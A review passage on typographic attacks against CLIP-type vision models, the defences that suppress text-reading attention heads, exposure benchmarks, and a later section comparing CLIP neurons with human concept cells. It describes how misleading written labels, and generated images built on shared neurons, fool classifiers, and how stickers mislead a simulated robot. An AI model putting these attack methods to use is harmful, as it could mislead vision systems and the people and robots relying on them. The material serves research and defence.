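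Across five models, accuracy on the altered ImageNet pictures rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the originals changed by less than one point. On three sets of photographs with real labels, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. The defence was far from complete, as the model that gained 22 points still scored 69% on the altered pictures, compared with 83% on the originals. Some other tasks had larger losses. For example, one model became 1.7 points less accurate at telling types of aircraft apart.

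In a separate test, the team left the heads on but varied how much the class token drew from the patches rather than from itself. The attacks became more effective when it drew more from the patches and less effective when it drew less. This is direct evidence that these heads carry the misleading words to the class token.

The weakness also affected a model that other researchers had built on CLIP to diagnose skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22 points, and switching off attention heads recovered up to 19 points.

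### Comparing the defences

Earlier defences relied less on knowledge of the network's internal workings. In 2022, Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues trained a projection, a fixed transformation of CLIP's vectors, to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. In 2023, Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui introduced Defense-Prefix, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and puts a learned token before each class name in the caption. Hufe and colleagues compared Defense-Prefix with their own method on one model, and their method did better on two of the three sets of labelled photographs but much worse on the third.

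Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined what the heads output as well as where they attend. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's activations using a few features from a large learned set, and gave each head its own features. In some heads, the images that activated a feature had little in common except similar written text. The team treated these as text heads and made the class token attend only to itself in those heads. A second method selected heads by how much the patches with text contributed to their features.

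The largest gain for any model on any test was 46.9 points. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across five vision transformers. The last two rows use the second selection method. The first column is for ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the other three are for photographs with misleading labels.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
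| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Text heads always suppressed | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Text heads suppressed only when unusually active | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 |

The advantage over Dyslexify is smaller than it looks here. In their own tests, which used more data, Hufe and colleagues reported averages of 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2 on the three sets of labelled photographs, the last of which is higher than Liu and colleagues' figure. The averages also don't show that the largest model lost 2.9 points on ordinary pictures in one configuration. Suppressing heads only when they were unusually active reduced this loss to 0.4 points, but protection was slightly weaker on average.

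Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers, but the highest-scoring head in Hufe and colleagues' smallest model was near the middle. Since both methods work, text probably reaches the class token at more than one stage.

None of this directly tests the neurons that Goh and colleagues described. Those neurons are in a convolutional network, which has no class token collecting information from layer to layer. Even in a vision transformer, switching off an attention head removes information before it reaches later neurons, so the gains would appear whether a few multimodal neurons or many neurons together turned the written word into the wrong answer.

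### How exposed models are

The SCAM benchmark contains 1,162 photographs of objects with handwritten notes, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. Nine people took the photographs with different phones. The model has to choose between the name of the object and the text on the note. Each photograph also has a version with a blank note, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions comes from the writing.

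Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of RN50-x4, the model whose neurons Goh and colleagues studied, fell much further, from 98.2% to 32.9%. Random guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the written word influenced this model's answers more than the object did. The average includes some weak models whose accuracy did not fall but was only about 73% even when the note was blank.

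SigLIP, a later Google model trained with a different loss function, was more resistant. Most versions scored between 81% and 90% with the writing visible. Among the CLIP-type models, larger notes caused more errors, but model size made no clear difference.

Many newer systems answer questions about pictures by connecting an image encoder to a large language model. LLaVA, an open system, uses an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP that scored only 33.9% by itself. LLaVA scored 58.4% with a small language model and 84.9% with a much larger one. The tests differ somewhat, since LLaVA answered a written question, but the results suggest that the encoder's output still contains information about the object and that a better language model can use it. LLaVA also receives the encoder's output for individual patches of the image. Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may help such systems less,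 because it only keeps text out of the class token.

Commercial models did better still. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost about three points and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about eight. These versions date from August 2024 and May 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to models from late 2026. The test is also easy in one sense, because the right answer is always one of two options in the question.

Westerhoff and colleagues found that adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference in the systems they tested. An instruction may work better if it reaches the image encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes written instructions and was more robust to misleading labels when told to ignore text. Researchers were still proposing new defences in summer 2026, including *Towards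 Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) and *QuISE* (2026), which is for systems with a language model.

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested a simulated household robot that had to find an object and move it somewhere else. They placed a sticker with the object's name along the robot's likely route. In 40 of 59 trials, the robot picked up the wrong thing, taking the sticker itself in 37 and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. The robot stored the false label in its map of the home, so it sometimes came back for the sticker after losing sight of it.

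The robot's original object detector was not vulnerable to written labels. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP and let it overrule the detector whenever the similarity between an object and the requested name reached 0.28. They justified this by noting that other robots rely on CLIP, and confirmed that one of these, which can navigate but not pick things up, was also vulnerable. The 59 trials were the only ones out of 1,199 in which, when no sticker was present, the robot could at least find the object, pick it up and carry it to the right place. The result shows how the effects of a misread label can spread through a robot built this way, but it doesn't measure the failure rate of any robot in use.

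## Whether one neuron stands for one concept, in networks and in brains

Goh and colleagues could interpret most of the CLIP neurons they sampled, but they found no neuron for San Francisco, though CLIP can recognize the city. Researchers studying CLIP have since focused less on single neurons and more on directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Meanwhile, neuroscientists recorded concept cells with more trials and larger samples. They now disagree about how many of these cells respond to a person's identity and how many respond to the appearance of a face.

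### Later tests of CLIP's neurons

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that larger networks did not have clearer neurons, even though they have more of them to divide among concepts. The study tested 767 units from nine image networks, two of them CLIP models. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every network, where guessing would give 50%. No network did better than Inception v1, the oldest and smallest of the nine.

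The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which one image was among the unit's strongest activators in all of ImageNet and the other was among its weakest. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, one of them a CLIP model, accuracy fell sharply. Participants had learned what activates a unit most, but not how it usually behaves. Goh and colleagues had found the same problem with the Africa neuron, whose strongest activations were a poor guide to its other activations.

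In both CLIP models, units in later layers were easier to interpret than units in earlier ones. Goh and colleagues sampled units from the last convolutional layer, so their figure of 76% is probably too high for the network as a whole.

An obvious way to find out how a neuron affects CLIP's answer is to replace its activation with an average value and see what changes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, argue that this fails, because many neurons carry the same information and the rest of the network makes up for the loss. They worked on vision transformers, where each layer has attention heads followed by a block of neurons, and they isolated one route from a neuron to the output: through the later attention heads and then directly into CLIP's image vector. A neuron's contribution by this route is

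*φ* = Σₕ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *a*ₕᵢ *r*ₕ

Here *p*ᵢ is the neuron's activation at position *i* in the image, and *a*ₕᵢ is how much the class token draws from that position through head *h*. The fixed vector *r*ₕ describes how head *h* passes the neuron's signal to the output.

Replacing these contributions with their averages for every neuron in a layer lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations instead, which lets later layers compensate, lowered it only to 52.3%. Through these contributions, each neuron significantly affected fewer than 2% of images.

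A neuron can be this selective and still respond to unrelated things. Because CLIP's image vectors can be compared with its text vectors, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each neuron's contribution with a short list of words or phrases. The list for one neuron was "snowy", "frost" and "advent", which are related. Another neuron was associated with stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The team used such overlaps to fool CLIP with generated pictures that included things that shared neurons with the wrong answer. This method automates the reasoning behind the piggy bank attack.

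Goh and colleagues had judged only 18% of their sample to be polysemantic. The two results concern different kinds of network and rest on different evidence, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the later one makes it harder to treat the Spider-Man neuron as typical of CLIP.

### Sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction in the space of neuron activations, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts.

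A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It takes the list of activations *v* that an image produces, turns it into a list of features *a*, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

*a* = *f*(*W*₁(*v* − *b*))

*v̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*

The list *a* is usually much longer than *v*. *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* are learned numbers, *f* turns negative values into zero, and each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. In the simplest version, training reduces

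‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ

The first term is small when the rebuilt activations are close to the original ones. The second is small when few features are active and their values are low. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a network has one neuron for bridges and one for fog, and a picture of San Francisco activates them at 3 and 4. The autoencoder has learned three directions, and *b* is zero. The last column multiplies each entry of a direction by the matching activation and adds the products.

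| Feature | Direction | Match with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Fog | (0, 1) | 4 |
| San Francisco | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as either 3 × bridges + 4 × fog, with a penalty of 7λ, or 5 × San Francisco, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second solution because its penalty is lower. The autoencoder then has a feature for San Francisco even though the network has no neuron for it. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* features with the highest values, so with *K* = 1 only San Francisco would remain.

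In 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to its language model Claude 3 Sonnet and reported features that respond to the same subject in text and in images. Pach and colleagues (2025) measured how specific such features are in CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They used a separate image network to judge the similarity between pairs of images, then averaged the results for each feature, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate it. The best feature in each autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 1, while the best of CLIP's original "neurons" scored about 0.01.

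This gap is a poor guide to how features compare with units like the Spider-Man neuron. The "neurons" in the comparison were entries in the vector that CLIP passes from layer to layer, or in its output vector, and Goh and colleagues studied neither. The entries also had almost identical scores, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less, as would be expected if each entry takes a middling value for nearly every image. In that case, the score only measures how alike two random images are. The gap was smaller when a CLIP model was used to measure similarity. For the last layer, the average was 0.48 without an autoencoder and between 0.54 and 0.62 with one.

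The score generally agrees with human judgment. In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 pairs of image sets, the majority judged the higher-scoring set more focused in 79% of the pairs. But more specific features reproduced CLIP's activations less well. An autoencoder limited to about 50 active features per image reproduced 74.9% of the variation in the activations, and its features had an average score of 0.07. With only one active feature per image, the average score rose to 0.37, but the autoencoder reproduced only 31.3% of the variation.

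Pach and colleagues also showed that adjusting a feature can change what a system does. They inserted an autoencoder between the image encoder and the language model in LLaVA, gave the system a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they increased the activation of one feature, which responded most strongly to images of pencils, the poem became more and more about pencils.

It is less clear how many features stand for a nameable concept. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on CLIP's final image vectors and matched the features with common words. A match counted only if the feature was close enough to the word's vector, was at least twice as close to it as to any other word, and was the best match available. Only 140 features, or about 2%, met all three conditions. This is probably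 an underestimate, because the vocabulary contained near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which could cause a clear feature for blue to fail. The count also ranged from 8 to 238 depending on the autoencoder's design, even with the same number of features.

Among the features that passed, one responded to both pictures of smiles and captions about smiling. Unlike the neurons from 2021, it can respond to actual text, because Zaigrajew and colleagues worked with the final vectors, which CLIP produces for both captions and pictures.

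Sparse autoencoders can also introduce errors. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests them on artificial data whose true features are known. In a standard autoencoder, general features did not activate when more specific ones did. In the same way, a feature for dogs might not respond to poodles, even if the network treats poodles as dogs.

Researchers have not agreed on what unit should replace the neuron. Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 defence against typographic attacks switches off text-reading heads, argue that the attention head is the key unit for separating written words from objects. They rely mainly on comparing features learned separately for each head with an equally large set learned from all the heads together.

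### Human recordings since 2020

Researchers cannot search a patient's brain for directions in the same way because they still record only a few dozen cells at a time. But they can repeat each picture more often, which lets them compare a cell's responses to different pictures of the same person.

In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) recorded 450 units in six patients. As in the 2009 study, they used three pictures, a written name and a spoken name for each person or thing, but they presented each stimulus 30 times, compared with six in many earlier studies. Thirty-five units responded, which gave 47 identities to analyse. The response was invariant across pictures for 77% of these identities, and it extended to the written name for 38% and to the spoken name for 45%. Only 28% met all three conditions, so the full pattern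 seen in the Oprah Winfrey cell is uncommon even among responsive cells.

Most pictures either triggered a cell's full response or left it at its resting level. When two pictures of the same person both triggered a response, the responses differed significantly in strength in only 20% of pairs. The figure was 35% for a picture and the written name, and 37% for a picture and the spoken name. A program that used spike counts to identify which picture the patient had seen did better than chance for only seven of the 35 units. Spike counts are noisy, so these analyses may have missed some smaller differences.

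The same cells also seem to respond to a person regardless of the setting. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn short stories that put the same person in two different places and situations. Of 33 units that responded to a person or place while the patients learned the stories, only one responded differently to the two stories. Of the 22 that were also analysable during recall, none did. A program using all the recorded units together could identify the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was unexpected because cells in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change.

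Niediek, Reber and colleagues published the most recent count in November 2026, in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one of the pictures in the test. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name, and the team classified only those as concept cells, which make up 27% of the selective units and 6% of all the units recorded. The study can't show that a concept cell responds to only one thing, because the team had excluded 25 units that responded to more than one picture. They also point out that any of the silent units might have been a concept cell for something they didn't show.

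### Familiar people or similar faces

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, propose that many cells that respond to several people respond to faces that look alike. The usual explanation is that the patient associates those people with one another. The team recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients over four experiments. In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons analysed, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several.

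The team then used a face-recognition network to place the photographs on a map, with similar faces close together. This network had no information about who the people were or what they did. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities who triggered a response lay in one region of the map. This total combines maps from four layers of the network. Each layer alone gave between 25 and 30 such neurons.

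Appearance and association are hard to separate because patients tended to rate people who looked alike as more closely associated. Cao and colleagues could compare the two explanations for 62 neurons, of which 16 followed appearance only, 6 association only, 21 both and 19 neither. These results do not rule out cells that respond to a concept.

The group found something similar for objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025). Of the 82 neurons that responded to several categories of object, 45 responded to categories that looked alike. One neuron that responded to chairs also responded to an indoor scene labelled "apple", which looked more like the chair pictures than like the other apple pictures.

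Quian Quiroga, who led the 2005 study, rejects the visual explanation in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026), written with Arruda. They object that Cao's team showed each photograph only once and used a weak threshold, so many of the responses could be false positives. This concern is serious because the team's first test allowed a 5% error rate, so about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would have passed it by chance, and only 155 passed both that test and the next one. But the team showed ten photographs of each celebrity, and random errors would not usually pick out people who look alike.

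Two details in the reply are inaccurate. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe the threshold as two standard deviations above the cell's baseline, but for faces it was two standard deviations above the cell's average response to all 50 celebrities. They also argue that the responses came too late for visual perception, citing a delay of 438 milliseconds, but that figure is for neurons that responded to a single person. The neurons that grouped similar faces responded after 264 milliseconds, earlier than the 387 milliseconds for neurons that followed associations.

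They argue further that associations between the celebrities could still explain the results. They cite a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Resemblance is unlikely to explain that cell's responses. But association can't easily explain another of Cao's results, in which cells responded more to strangers' faces that fell inside the region mapped with celebrities. Both kinds of cell probably exist, and studies with more repetitions of each picture are needed to show how common each is.

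### CLIP neurons and concept cells compared

| | Multimodal neurons in CLIP | Concept cells |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images, including images of words | Pictures, written names and often spoken names; also active during recall |
| Strength of response | Graded | Nearly all-or-nothing |
| Other people | Associated people, more weakly | Associated people, and possibly people who look alike |
| Share of units | 76% of a sample of 50 were interpretable; the number that were multimodal is unknown | 6% of units in the 2026 recordings |
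| How associations form | Training on 400 million captioned images | Personal experience, sometimes within one session |
| Role | Matching images with captions | Probably memory for events |

CLIP's multimodal neurons do resemble the Halle Berry neuron in that both respond to a subject in photographs and in writing, even though the images share no visual features. Neurons of both kinds usually respond to other things too, so neither kind supports the strict grandmother cell hypothesis, in which a neuron responds to only one concept.

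The difference in the share of units means little. A patient sees hundreds of pictures at most, so most of the patient's cells are never tested with the thing they respond to. The CLIP figure also includes every neuron that the team could interpret, even those that respond only to a colour or a shape.

The contrast between graded and all-or-nothing responses is more informative, particularly for people who are associated with each other. The Trump neuron responds to Mike Pence, but less than to Trump. In 2020, Rey and colleagues studied cells that responded to two different people or things, and found that response strength differed significantly in only 14% of the pairs. However, the CLIP team deliberately sampled images across the whole range of activation, whereas the patients saw a few pictures that earlier screening had selected for strong responses. Showing CLIP the pictures the patients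 saw would be a fairer test, but none of these studies did so.

CLIP and the brain differ more clearly in how they learn. CLIP learns its associations during training, and its weights stay fixed while it classifies images. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which patients learned to pair things they had not previously connected, and some cells that responded to one item began to respond to the other as well. In about half of these cases, the new response was as fast as the original one, which suggests that the cell itself had changed and was not just responding because the patient remembered the original picture.

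Concept cells can also fire without any matching input. In Niediek and colleagues' study, cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before a picture appeared, while the patient was trying to recall it. CLIP's image encoder computes a neuron's activation only when it receives an image, and earlier images don't affect the result.

CLIP's neurons may have a closer counterpart elsewhere in the brain. Arruda and Quian Quiroga distinguish memory for events, which links things that happened to occur together, from general knowledge, which is organized into categories and depends more on the outer layers of the brain. CLIP's neurons for birds, dogs and regions are organized more like general knowledge than like memory for events. But researchers have recorded very few single human neurons in the front of the temporal lobe, the area that seems most important for general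 knowledge, so they can't yet make the comparison.
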